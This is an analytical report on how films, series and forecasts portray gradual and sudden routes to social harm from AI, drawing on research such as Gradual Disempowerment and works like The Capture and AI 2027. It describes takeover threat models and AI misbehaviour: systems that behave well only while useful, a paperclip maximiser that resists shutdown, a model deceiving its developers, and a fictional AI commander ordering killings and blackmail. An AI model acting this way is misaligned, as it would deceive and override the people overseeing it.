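# How fiction portrays gradual routes to social harm from AI, and how audiences understand them

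## Gradual and sudden routes to harm from AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a subject of popular fiction for about a century, and many of the best-known stories are takeover plots, in which an AI or a group of robots turns on humanity and seizes power, usually suddenly and on purpose. Researchers who worry about AI have described takeovers too, but some also describe a slower process, in which people hand over work and decisions a little at a time, each time for a sensible reason, and end up living under institutions that no longer serve them. In this report, a gradual route is a sequence in which AI already in use leads to social harm through many small decisions, none of which is a disaster in itself.

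Gradual harm from AI is an awkward subject for a film because it has no villain and no single decisive event. Whether fiction can still portray it depends partly on how the harm would come about. Researchers disagree about that and about whether such harm is likely.

### Losing influence without a revolt

The fullest account is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025 and presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It starts with the reasons institutions serve people. People control institutions explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also need people in order to run. A factory needs workers, who can walk out, and a government needs taxpayers with incomes and soldiers who will follow its orders. This dependence protects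 people, although nobody designed it to, and AI that can do both the labour and the thinking would remove it.

In the economy, the first firm replaces its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its rivals follow to avoid losing customers. People lose their wages and then their say in business decisions, since a manager who insists on reading everything slows the firm down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps several routes to disaster, describes the worst outcome of this one, in which people without paid work cannot afford to live.

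In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues also argue, in a point even one of their critics admires, that ways of life that left people unable to work have tended to die out because societies depended on human work. Once societies no longer depend on it, ideas that are bad for people can spread even if they leave people unable to work.

In government, politicians first ask AI systems what the law says, then ask which laws to pass, and then have the systems write them. A government funded by taxes on AI firms also has less reason to keep its citizens healthy or content. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the end point as an effective bureaucracy without democratic participation. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect its AI-equipped security forces to hold off any revolution.

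Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse, even if no AI system seeks power and no person intends harm. A worker who has lost her job would ordinarily look to the state for help, but the state no longer depends on her taxes, and the firms that replaced her have money for lobbying. She could try to persuade other voters, but much of what they read now comes from AI systems, and they may be used to the idea that these systems have better judgment than politicians.

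Paul Christiano (2019), a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), had described something close to this in a post called *What failure looks like*. He argued that trial and error works much better for goals that can be measured over a short period, such as fewer reported crimes, than for goals like actually preventing crime, and that AI widens this gap. In his example, law enforcement pursues a public sense of security and ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People vaguely sense that something is wrong, but they are also getting richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind the others. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

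Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In the second half of his post, about going out with a bang, he argues that training may also produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only as long as that is useful to them. During a war or a natural disaster, many of them could fail at once, when society can no longer manage without them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes a slow process that ends in a sudden event. In what Kasirzadeh calls the accumulative hypothesis, manipulation, surveillance, security breaches and economic disruption weaken a society until a fairly modest shock makes it collapse. So a story can end in a sudden collapse and still show a gradual route to harm, if the collapse results from the small decisions that came before it.

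### Doubts about the gradual route, and about both

Most older writing on AI catastrophe describes a quicker route to harm. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and traces it to two claims associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have a trivial or terrible aim. The other is that almost any aim gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips might kill people so that they cannot switch it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips. This could happen without a long decline of institutions beforehand, as long as the machine became powerful enough before anyone stopped it.

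*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, puts a number on the comparison. It concerns a world where engineers have solved alignment and all humans lose power anyway, and the guess is that such a world is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The number comes from a couple of days' thought, as the post admits, but there are reasons behind it:

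- Wages may disappear, but people own the companies, so the income still goes to people.
- Audiences with money still decide which culture sells.
- The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and every motive to listen.
- A slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond.

Most of these reasons explain why owners and rulers would keep their influence. According to the same post, it is far more convincing that most people gradually lose influence while a small elite keeps it. This is a large concession, because a society in which nearly everyone has lost their say has suffered social harm, even if the people at the top are doing well.

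Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether keeping people in control puts a company at a lasting disadvantage or only delays it once. Two rival companies might each tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible, with one also insisting that its people keep control. If that condition slows the careful company every week, it will keep losing ground, and in the end only companies without the condition will survive. If engineers can instead make AI trustworthy once and build on that, the careful company faces a single delay and may do fine. Zvi Mowshowitz takes the pessimistic side in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects gradual disempowerment by default if nothing faster goes wrong first, even with AI that is aligned to its user and developer.

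Jedlička instead criticises these scenarios because the people in them hardly do anything. In the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, he finds plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. Yet people have often resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects organised blocs to form for and against AI, and countries to take different approaches. His examples cannot show that resistance would succeed, and he grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Still, it would be strange for a society to slide into ruin without a strike or a lawsuit, and a scriptwriter who left them out would deserve the same criticism.

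The takeover literature has gaps too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. Almost none discussed the material, economic and political conditions on which any AI system depends. The reviewers want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society now. They ran their search in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, so the review does not cover it.

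Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think the fear of losing control to superintelligent AI is overstated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, a technology whose large effects arrived slowly because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks, to drastic controls on AI, and they argued for it again in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, disputes nearly all of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first aligning it.

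The "normal technology" view allows for a gradual route to harm. On this view, social harm will come from the way people and technology interact, which makes it hard to foresee. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and the damage done by chatbots that flatter their users. The view rejects the idea that technology alone decides where a society ends up.

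### Five questions to put to a story

A gradual route starts from AI already in use, a growing category that in 2026 includes chatbots that people consult about their work and private lives, companion apps, tools that write software, and agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The route also includes people's reactions to AI. Jedlička, writing in August 2026, lists hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and resistance to job losses. He adds that who or what the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it.

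*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, suggests a possible early step toward gradual harm. People will probably compete with colleagues who work with an AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. If these mixed teams win because they are faster, while their output drifts away from what people value, the drift spreads through important work. The study also warns against treating deference to a machine as harmful in itself, so a story about harm has to show more than a character taking a chatbot's advice.

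Five questions help to judge whether it does:

1. Does the story start from a system in use today?
2. Does each step have someone with an understandable reason to take it?
3. Does harm build up over many decisions?
4. Does the story show why checks fail?
5. Does the harm reach society and not only the hero?

In an invented example, a county benefits office has a backlog of eleven weeks, so its manager buys a system that summarises applications for the caseworkers. It saves time and everyone likes it. The next version adds a recommendation to each summary. Caseworkers nearly always agree with it, and the manager, who has a budget to meet, sets a target of six minutes per case, which leaves no time to disagree. When two caseworkers retire, she does not replace them. The finance department then asks for fewer overpayments, and the supplier adjusts the system. The office counts overpayments but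 not the people who were wrongly refused and gave up, so its results improve and neighbouring counties buy the same product. Claimants can appeal, but the appeal panel reads the same system's summary. The union protests about the job losses and wins better redundancy pay. A newspaper finds one shocking case, and the office apologises and corrects it. After six years, thousands of families across the region cannot pay their rent, and no one left on the staff can process a claim by hand.

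This story passes all five tests. Software that summarises documents is ordinary. The manager wants to clear a backlog, the finance department wants to stop waste, and neither is malicious. No single purchase or target does the damage. Checks exist, and the plot explains why each one fails. The appeal panel depends on the system it is meant to correct, the union bargains over something else, and the newspaper treats a pattern as a single mistake. The harm also extends well beyond one household.

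Small changes to the script would make it a poor example of gradual harm. If the software had secretly decided to starve the poor, the film would become a small-scale takeover story, and the human reasons behind each step would no longer matter. If the film instead followed one mother who loses her benefits, fights the office and gets her money back in the last scene, it might be a better film. But the audience would see a wrong done to her and put right, with the other families only in the background, so the fifth answer would be doubtful at best.

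The five questions test whether a story lays out a gradual route to harm, and a story can pass even if the harm never happens. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, or with Bostrom, can use the questions without changing their mind about what is likely.

A critic can watch closely to find out whether fiction can show a gradual route to harm from AI, but learning whether viewers believe it requires asking them. Their belief depends on what researchers call perceived realism, which is how far an audience judges that a story could happen and that its events follow from one another. Even a believable story may not change opinions, since people can picture a future vividly without expecting it. To learn whether a film changed viewers' opinions of AI, a researcher needs to compare them with similar people who did not see it, because those who choose to watch a film about AI going wrong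 may already have been worried.

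## What kinds of AI harm films and series show

Journalists writing about AI in films often start from the takeover plot. DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025) puts the common view in its title, and RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue* treats the science fiction films *Atlas* and *The Creator* as two more versions of a familiar story. Recalled examples are weak evidence of how common this plot is, because people could also easily recall friendly robots if asked. A fairer test is to sort a long list of films into categories and count how many fall into each.

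The kinds of harm a study finds depend heavily on which films and series it includes. In 2020 a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film database IMDb returned 735 titles, according to SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024), an article about a book by Nadine Hammele. Hammele considered only Western feature films and left out cyborgs and robots from alien planets. Other researchers have included any work with a robot in it.

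### Loyal robots and bad owners

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (2021), Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues examined 134 science fiction films, all with IMDb scores above 5. They found 108 different robots, counting each once even if it returned in sequels, and tagged them by job, appearance, intelligence and behaviour. Of the 59 robots that work as servants or assistants, 49 are loyal to their owners.

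That seems to contradict the journalists, but the sample includes films like *Star Wars*, where robots are part of the crew and the story is about something else. Counting robots also misses harm that no robot commits. The list includes the two lovable robots from *WALL-E* but not the film's humans, who have let machines do everything for so long that they can hardly walk.

For *Untold AI* (2018), on his blog Sci-fi Interfaces, Chris Noessel took about 120 films and series, starting with *Metropolis* (1927), and asked what each one implies people should do about AI now. He found 35 lessons. The most common is that AI will be a useful servant, followed by the lesson that evil people will use AI for evil ends. AI trying to subjugate humanity comes third, and AI trying to eliminate humanity only fourteenth. The lesson closest to a gradual route, that people will rely on AI too much and lose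 skills and some of their humanity, is nineteenth. Noessel also scored each title's attitude to AI from −2 to 2, and the average was slightly negative.

Takeovers are common on screen but are not the standard story, at least by number of titles. That count doesn't reflect viewing time. Noessel gives *Star Trek: The Next Generation* the same weight as one *Avengers* film, though he points out that audiences have probably spent far more time with the series' android, who wants to be human, than with the film's robot, who wants to destroy humanity.

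An uprising is also only one of four fears that Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, identified in a survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works. They paired each fear with a hope:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
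| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Control separates the two sides of each pair. Someone who owns the machines can enjoy a life without work, while someone who has lost a job to them is unemployed. The scheme fits gradual harm well because people take the first steps towards such harm hoping for something good, and because obsolescence and alienation can happen without a revolt. But Cave and Dihal sorted themes rather than individual works, and they combined fiction with non-fiction, so their scheme can't be used to work out what share of films deal with obsolescence. Cave, Dihal and Coughlan later used it to survey the public in *Scary Robots*.

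*Visions of AI in Popular Culture*, a report by students at SWPS University in Poland, interprets selected films and series, partly with a market-research technique for uncovering how people think about a subject. It does not count plots either. Alongside this work, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,008 Poles in May 2023. Their most common worries were AI in human form (48%), AI that no longer depends on people (47%) and close relationships between people and AI (45%). These worries fit film robots better than software in a benefits office. People may have picked them up from films, from the news or from each other, and the resemblance does not show which.

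### The stories Noessel could not find

Noessel mainly wanted to find the stories that nobody tells, so he made a second list to compare with the first. He collected manifestos about AI from the web and from books, and condensed their recommendations into imperatives, such as "AI must be free from bias". He then linked each lesson from the screen to every imperative it illustrates. For example, he linked the lesson that AI will seek to subjugate humanity to two imperatives: AI must not do what people don't want it to do, and its goals must match theirs. He set a few items aside, including lessons that the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, lists as myths, and then looked for any items that had no link.

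Twelve lessons from films and series had no counterpart in the manifestos. One of them, that machines will spontaneously develop feelings or consciousness, was the tenth most common on screen. Noessel also found 22 imperatives in the manifestos that films and series illustrate and 27 that they do not. A month later, he added Google's AI principles and a manifesto he had helped to write, which raised the number of imperatives not illustrated to 29.

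Some of the missing imperatives, such as funding AI research, have little to do with social harm. Others bear directly on a gradual route:

- managing labour markets that AI has upended
- making sure that everyone shares in the benefits
- letting anyone affected by an AI decision object and ask for a human review
- making AI systems give understandable reasons, especially in court cases, and say how confident they are
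- finding measurements that show when AI's effects are heading somewhere dangerous

Noessel adds that AI on screen always works, so audiences never see the damage done by a system that doesn't. The invented story of the county benefits office, with its useless appeals and one-sided statistics, would fill several of these gaps.

This list calls for caution because Noessel did the tagging himself, and he calls it more of a craft than a science. He had to guess what audiences would conclude, and a story about one tyrannical computer may carry no lesson about other computers. Each imperative is also a remedy, and a film can show a problem without its remedy. *Metropolis*, for example, deals with labour by showing rich people using a robot against poor workers, even though no one in the film manages the labour market.

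The choice of titles matters even more. When Noessel drew up his list, he left out some comic robots, such as the Fembots in the *Austin Powers* films, and "mundane" technology, such as the automatic doors in *Star Trek*. He wanted to include everyday AI if a story showed it doing hard-to-see damage across a society. But he also thought narrow AI, his term for systems that handle one kind of task, was nearly irrelevant to his question, because it already exists and nobody needs fiction to speculate about it. Anyone looking for gradual harm would start with those systems. He suspected that his data underrepresented them, since they tend to appear in the background of a scene, where a viewer has to look for them.

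### Everyday AI

Experts on AI have noticed similar gaps. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 researchers from fields including computing, literature and education in the summer of 2020. The interviewees thought the dominant stories were polarised between positive ones, in which AI solves all the world's problems or works like magic, and negative ones, in which a superintelligence takes over or AI threatens people's livelihoods and safety. They said there were too few stories about ordinary uses, such as logistics, gardening, care for the elderly and public services. Chubb and colleagues think this is partly because less sensational stories attract less attention and advertising. One interviewee spoke of a "story crisis". Chubb and colleagues used the phrase in their title, though they doubted that it was quite accurate.

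The interviewers say that they studied what experts believe about stories, not the stories themselves. Their interviews give Noessel's list only weak support, since the experts may have had the same few famous films in mind. Many of the stories the experts found missing are also hopeful ones about what people might want from AI in daily life. *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an elderly burglar acquires a care robot, goes some way towards filling that gap, but it doesn't show how a society comes to harm.

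*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) divides stories about AI into two kinds. Strong narratives give AI human or superhuman faculties, as in stories about conscious machines or superintelligence. Weak narratives deal with systems that exist and do particular jobs, such as voice assistants and chatbots. Bory and colleagues think strong narratives dominate science fiction, though they mention exceptions, including many episodes of *Black Mirror* and Steven Soderbergh's *Kimi* (2022), a thriller about a voice assistant. They base this claim on earlier scholarship, not on a count of their own. They would like public debate to centre on weak narratives, because they fear that talk of a future superintelligence will otherwise draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and fake images.

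The distinction helps with only the first of the five questions, whether a story starts from a system in use today. *Kimi* starts from a plausible product, but its plot is about a single crime and the attempt to cover it up. A gradual route can also begin as a weak AI narrative and end as a strong one. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing their influence because AI eventually does most of their work as well as they can. The line between weak and strong AI has also become harder to draw. Bory and colleagues class chatbots as weak AI because they work in a narrow area, but that poorly describes a system that both gives personal advice and writes software.

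### Newer releases

The counts by Noessel and by Saffari and colleagues stop before 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. They may have become outdated quickly, because about a third of the films Saffari and colleagues examined came from the last five years of their period. The themes had already changed before 2020. Noessel found that stories about AI that is evil for no reason came mainly from 1965 to 1985. By the 2010s, stories about AI deceiving people, by passing as human or faking media, had become more popular, and no single lesson dominated.

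Later studies use different methods. Peiro (2025) combined a computer analysis of text with interpretation, and found that portrayals of AI are polarised by place, period and gender. The journal accepted the article in May 2024, so it cannot cover the releases of the following two years. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a model trained to identify AI characters and villains in more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. This is a good way to test whether AI is usually the villain, but a poor way to find gradual harm, which may involve no villain or AI character and which a short plot summary could easily leave out. The website Fictionphile sorts a small set of 61 films by how they end, which is also a poor way to find gradual harm because the gradual route comes before the ending.

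No one seems to have used the same categories to count the kinds of AI harm in films and series from 2025 and 2026 and in older ones, so it is unclear whether the mix has changed since chatbots became common. A few striking new series would not settle the question, because earlier decades had exceptions too.

### Conflict, work and power

One explanation for the many takeovers is that drama needs conflict. X's *Celebrating the Positive Potential for Robotics Through Film*, a company blog post that regrets how gloomy Hollywood's robots are, acknowledges that adversity makes for good stories. Noessel thinks an evil AI is also a convenient villain, because audiences can hate it without condemning any country or ideology. Careful work, by contrast, is slow and repetitive, and films usually reduce it to a montage. One of the story ideas that Noessel offers writers for filling the gaps also ends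 in a takeover. In it, a politician stirs up fear of AI and ends public funding for it, and secret corporate and military systems then flourish and take control.

A conflict in a story needs only people who want incompatible things. For example, a caseworker who thinks a claimant is being cheated can clash with a manager who has a target of six minutes per case, while the software stays in the background. Noessel suggests that police and courtroom series, with their proven formulas, could easily take up the monitoring of AI. He also thinks television may have room for slow processes that a film would cut.

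Critics do not seem to dislike stories about gradual harm from AI. Noessel averaged the scores on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews, for the titles behind each lesson. Titles in which AI diminishes its users averaged 95%, against 55% for those in which it tries to eliminate humanity. The gap does not prove that gradual harm makes better films, because he gave each *Black Mirror* episode the high score of the whole series and critics may have been praising the acting. It is still some evidence that the subject need not be dull.

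Another reply is that robot stories have always been about society. Saffari and colleagues note that screenwriters use cruelty to robots as a metaphor for racism, xenophobia and class divisions. On this reading, a robot revolt represents a workers' revolt, and the owners are to blame. The oldest example is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* describes how the play's artificial servants rise up against their masters. Before the uprising, cheap robots have replaced human workers everywhere, governments have used them as soldiers, and people have stopped having children. In the ten years or so between the first and second acts, people come to depend on robots for nearly everything, mostly because robots are cheap. A count of plots would class the play as a takeover story, but that describes only the ending.

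## How individual works build a route from today's AI to social harm

Going through a story scene by scene can show what a count of plots can't, such as how *R.U.R.* gets from cheap robots to a dying humanity and whether each stage follows from the one before. Five recent works are useful test cases because their forms differ so much. *Years and Years* (2019) follows one family for fifteen years. "Common People" (2025), an episode of the anthology series *Black Mirror*, is about a couple and a subscription. The third series of the BBC thriller *The Capture* (2026) features a military unit that obeys its planning AI, and *Cupertino* (2026) is an American drama about lawyers who sue AI companies. *AI 2027* (2025) is a forecast written as a story. These works were picked for variety, so they can't show what is typical. Another viewer might well answer some of the five questions differently.

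### A family, a couple and a law firm

Russell T Davies's *Years and Years* follows the Lyons family, from Manchester, from 2019 to 2034. They meet for birthdays and argue on group calls, and between these scenes news montages move quickly through the years. AI is only one of their troubles. Celeste, an accountant, loses her job to software. Her husband Stephen loses their savings when a bank fails and ends up working as a courier. Meanwhile Vivienne Rook, a businesswoman known for saying outrageous things on television, becomes prime minister.

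In the last episode of *Years and Years*, the grandmother, Muriel, tells everyone at dinner that the state of the world is their own fault. One of her examples is the supermarket checkout. When machines replaced the women at the tills, she says, people grumbled, but nobody walked out or wrote a letter of complaint. They secretly liked the change because they no longer had to look a badly paid woman in the eye. Her speech describes a nearly complete gradual route, in which people accept an ordinary machine for a slightly shabby reason and don't protest. But the series doesn't show the machines being introduced one by one, and its worst harm, a network of camps where the government leaves refugees to die, has little to do with AI.

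"Common People" does show the steps. Amanda, a teacher, has a brain tumour, and a start-up called Rivermind offers to replace the diseased tissue and run that part of her mind from its servers. The surgery is free and the subscription costs $300 a month. She and her husband Mike then discover that she can't leave the coverage area unless they pay for a better plan. Customers on the cheap plan start sleeping longer, because the company is using their brains as spare computing power. Later Amanda begins reciting adverts mid-conversation without knowing it, including in front of her pupils. Each upgrade removes a problem that Rivermind created, and Mike pays for the upgrades by humiliating himself for strangers on a livestreaming site.

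Nothing like Rivermind exists, and it is hardly AI in the usual sense. Only its pricing is drawn from real life. Still, each decision follows from the last more clearly than in the other four stories, because Amanda will die if they cancel, so every payment makes sense. The story also follows only two people. Other customers are presumably going through the same thing, but the audience barely meets them.

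*Cupertino*, created by Robert and Michelle King, who also made *The Good Wife*, follows two lawyers, Michael Price and Olivia Siffre, who lose their jobs at an AI company and set up a firm to represent people the industry has hurt. The New Republic lists some of their clients: a woman whose liver transplant depends on an AI's decision, badly paid workers who train models, and a mother whose son killed his father on a chatbot's instructions. Olivia has a case of her own because a company copied her voice and personality for a sexualised assistant. Most of these cases start from AI systems that already exist, although the firm also briefly represents what may be the first artificial general intelligence, which wants to sue its makers to get its safety guardrails back.

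The series also gives a good explanation of why a legal check fails. Price and Siffre can hardly fight the AI companies because nearly every lawyer in the area already works for them or has money in them, which can happen without anyone plotting it. The companies also pay settlements to stay out of court, and a settlement can satisfy one client while the product stays on sale. The series is weaker on motive. The New Republic calls the founders "mostly scuzzbags and morons", but a founder's greed explains very little about why a decent hospital would let software rank its patients. A hospital could have respectable reasons, such as wanting to treat similar patients alike, and an episode about those reasons would be closer to a gradual route to harm.

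### How *The Capture* arrives at an AI commander

The first two series of *The Capture* are about Correction, a secret programme in which intelligence officers fake video evidence. Series 3 depends on Correction, so the route to social harm has to start with that programme.

Correction begins with a real frustration among officers, who sometimes know that a person is planning an attack but can't prove it in court. The programme's first target, according to Fear, in *The Capture series 3 ending explained*, was James Whitlock, who had sent death threats to councillors and magistrates. Police hacked his devices and found a murder manifesto and a filmed confession. When he took fright and deleted them, the police used Correction to recreate them, and he was sentenced to eighteen years. Gemma Garland, the MI5 officer who ran the programme, later defends it by citing attacks that MI5 had failed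 to stop and a public tired of excuses.

The excuses then get weaker. In series 1, campaigners fake a video of a soldier, Shaun Emery, attacking his barrister. They plan to reveal after his trial that she is alive, which would expose the programme. A CIA chief, Frank Napier, has her killed instead, which makes the false story true, and Emery goes to prison. Garland still insists that her colleagues fake only things that really happened. In series 2, the faking moves from recordings to live television, and from spies to a private data company. The company fakes live interviews with a minister, Isaac Turner, because it wants to make him prime minister. The detective Rachel Carey takes over one of these interviews and uses it to reveal Correction to the public.

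At the start of series 3, society seems to have responded sensibly. There is a public inquiry, and Carey, now acting head of counter-terrorism policing, is launching a camera network called Veritas. *Caught on camera* (Pickard, 2026) explains that each camera sends footage to both an internal drive and the online network. If someone alters the online version, the two no longer match and the system raises an alarm. At the launch, a gunman kills Turner. Carey sees the gunman's face, but the footage shows Whitlock, who is out of prison. The man she saw is later introduced as her new boss.

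He is really William Walker, a soldier in a secret unit that answers to MI6. His commander, Colonel Figgis, takes instructions from someone called Simon, and in episode five Carey learns that Simon is an AI. The unit had first used Simon to support and map operations, then to carry them out and command them. Simon could weigh more risks than any officer on the ground, and the aim was "eradicating human error", a respectable aim, especially for a unit that loses people. In a flashback to a year earlier, 22 hostages die and Walker barely survives when a rescue in Russian-occupied Ukraine goes wrong. The unit fits a device in his chest that improves his performance and tracks him.

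Simon then predicts that Turner would start a war with Russia as prime minister, and orders Walker to kill him. Walker refuses until the unit's doctor turns the implant down so far that he can hardly function. Simon has also ordered Carey's death, but she looks like one of the hostages and Simon expects Walker to lose his nerve, so it plans to ruin her reputation instead. Blackmail neutralizes two of her colleagues, one of whom has tampered with the Veritas feed.

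In the finale, Carey uses Correction herself. No real recording of Turner's murder is available, so she has one faked that shows the actual killer, Walker, committing it. Figgis's unit immediately floods the internet with false evidence that Walker was a Russian agent, and Britain starts preparing for a war that will bring the higher military spending Figgis wants. Figgis tells Carey that the unit had asked Simon what it would take to make her use Correction.

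The story begins plausibly, with a military unit consulting an AI planning system. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast from March 2026 (Bateman and Manson, 2026), discussed which military decisions were being automated and an American war in Iran that was already being called the first full-scale AI war. But the plot skips the most important step, from taking the system's advice to obeying it. In TV Guide's synopsis of episode four, the squadron is still seeking advice from Simon, who suggests "executive action". By the end, government figures "wholly defer" to it, according to Vincenty's *The Capture Season 3 Ending Explained*. To explain the change, the story offers a slogan about statistics and a commander who already believes it. The change would have been easier to believe if viewers had seen an officer overrule Simon once, lose people, and decide never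 to do it again.

One reason for the gap is that Simon's identity is a twist. Viewers have to think he is a man until episode five, so the series can't show them people gradually coming to depend on a machine. The pace also leaves little room for a gradual route, which unfolds largely in people's everyday lives. The producer, Derek Ritchie, told Pickard that every episode has an action set piece or a big moment for a character, and that there is none "where we just see how everyone's getting on".

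The checks on Simon fail because conspirators run them, including the police commissioner, a former home secretary and the judge who chairs the inquiry. In the invented benefits office, by contrast, the appeal panel does its honest best but fails because it is working from a bad summary. Force, like conspiracy, reduces how much the story has to explain. In *The Capture*, Walker's obedience needs little explanation once he has a device in his chest that can stop his heart.

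The conspiracy also makes it unclear who is in charge. Walker calls the unit an "AI worshipping cult", but according to Fear, he also suggests that Simon's forecast about Turner would have been whatever suited the military and its suppliers. If so, a small elite is using Simon to get what it wants. One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* found that outcome much more convincing than everyone losing power.

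Carey's decision to fake the footage is the best step in the show's route to social harm. She has fought Correction for three series, she is telling the truth about the killer, and she has no other way to prove it. The police had the same excuse in Whitlock's case, and now it tempts the person most likely to resist it. A story would need no secret society to get from there to a country where nobody trusts video. Unfortunately, Figgis then reveals that Simon planned it.

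### From far-fetched to prescient

Ben Chanan, who created *The Capture*, had the idea in about 2012, while directing a documentary on a plot to bring down airliners. In Script Magazine's *Big Brother Messing With You*, he recalls that he interviewed British and American counter-terrorism officials about the difference between intelligence and evidence, and wondered what would happen if someone could turn one into the other. Researchers, including one who had worked in counter-terrorism, advised him on the scripts, and police security advisers helped with the control-room set. The writers also pitch ideas that may be too far-fetched, to find out how far they can go, and they give the plot a relatable victim, such as an ordinary soldier. The research Chanan describes is about policing and proof, and it shows in the Whitlock case, which is much more developed than the account of how a regiment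 comes to obey software.

Reviewers in 2019 did not find the series especially believable. In his Irish Times review, *The Capture*, Peter Crawley called it "serviceable but glib" and complained that it hinted at a complicated conspiracy before establishing sharper details. The Arts Desk's reviewer suspected that real police officers would shout "If only!" at the resources on screen. As late as November 2022, a researcher wrote in The Conversation's *Deepfakes are being used for good* that Chanan's scenario was unlikely in the near future. The researcher had spent months trying and failing to make a broadcast-quality deepfake of Margaret Thatcher.

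By March 2026 the series' reputation had improved. Stolworthy, in *The Independent*, recalled that critics had dismissed it as "preposterous" and "utter bobbins", but called it the most prescient show on television. Holliday Grainger, who plays Carey, told him that anyone on TikTok can now do what only military technicians did in series 1. Chanan said he now has to keep asking whether he is ahead of reality or behind it. The Arts Desk's *The Capture, Series 3, BBC One review* also said the gadgetry had become "almost commonplace".

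Specialists were more careful in The Conversation's *The Capture season three* (2026), where experts in facial recognition and AI sorted the real technology from the invented. In studies, people spot deepfakes only about half the time, no better than chance. But the experts said that nobody could yet make a high-quality fake instantly, or break into any camera or live broadcast and play whatever they liked, and that political deepfakes tend not to work as well as they do in the show. The series was right that fake video would become common and that people would fall for it, but the live hijacking that drives most of its plots was still invented.

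Stolworthy published his article as series 3 began, a month before the episode that reveals what Simon is, and he avoided spoilers. His praise is therefore for a series about faked video and can't be taken as a verdict on the story of a unit that obeys an AI. The experts had ended by asking whether AI might one day make deepfakes for its own purposes, and said they would like to see Carey deal with that.

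Some of the old complaints also persisted. The Arts Desk noted that Turner dies in front of a room full of journalists and police, yet only Carey seems to see the killer's face. The reviewer still gave it four stars. A viewer can apparently find the technology believable and the plot ridiculous and still enjoy the programme. Although the programme was called prescient, its average audience fell from 5.66 million viewers for series 1 to 3.81 million for series 2 and about 3.1 million for series 3.

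### A forecast written as a story

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows an invented company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It starts with the clumsy AI agents of 2025 and moves forward in dated sections, which cover several months each until the end of 2026 and then one month each through 2027. OpenBrain uses each model to speed up research on the next, and its staff understand less and less of the work. By autumn 2027, they have evidence that their newest model is deceiving them, and a small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it while DeepCent is only a couple of months behind.

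At that point the reader can choose between two endings. In one, the committee carries on. AI spreads through the government and the economy, apparently to everyone's benefit, then kills all humans in 2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* recounts. In the other, the company slows down and switches to models that people can monitor. Humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

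*AI 2027* is therefore a gradual route that turns into a takeover plot in one of its two endings, much like the second half of Christiano's post. It portrays motives very well, because nearly everyone in it is worried about a real competitor. The branching form is a problem, though, because both endings depend on one committee vote. This makes the committee seem to decide the future, while the hundreds of earlier decisions that put it in that position look like background.

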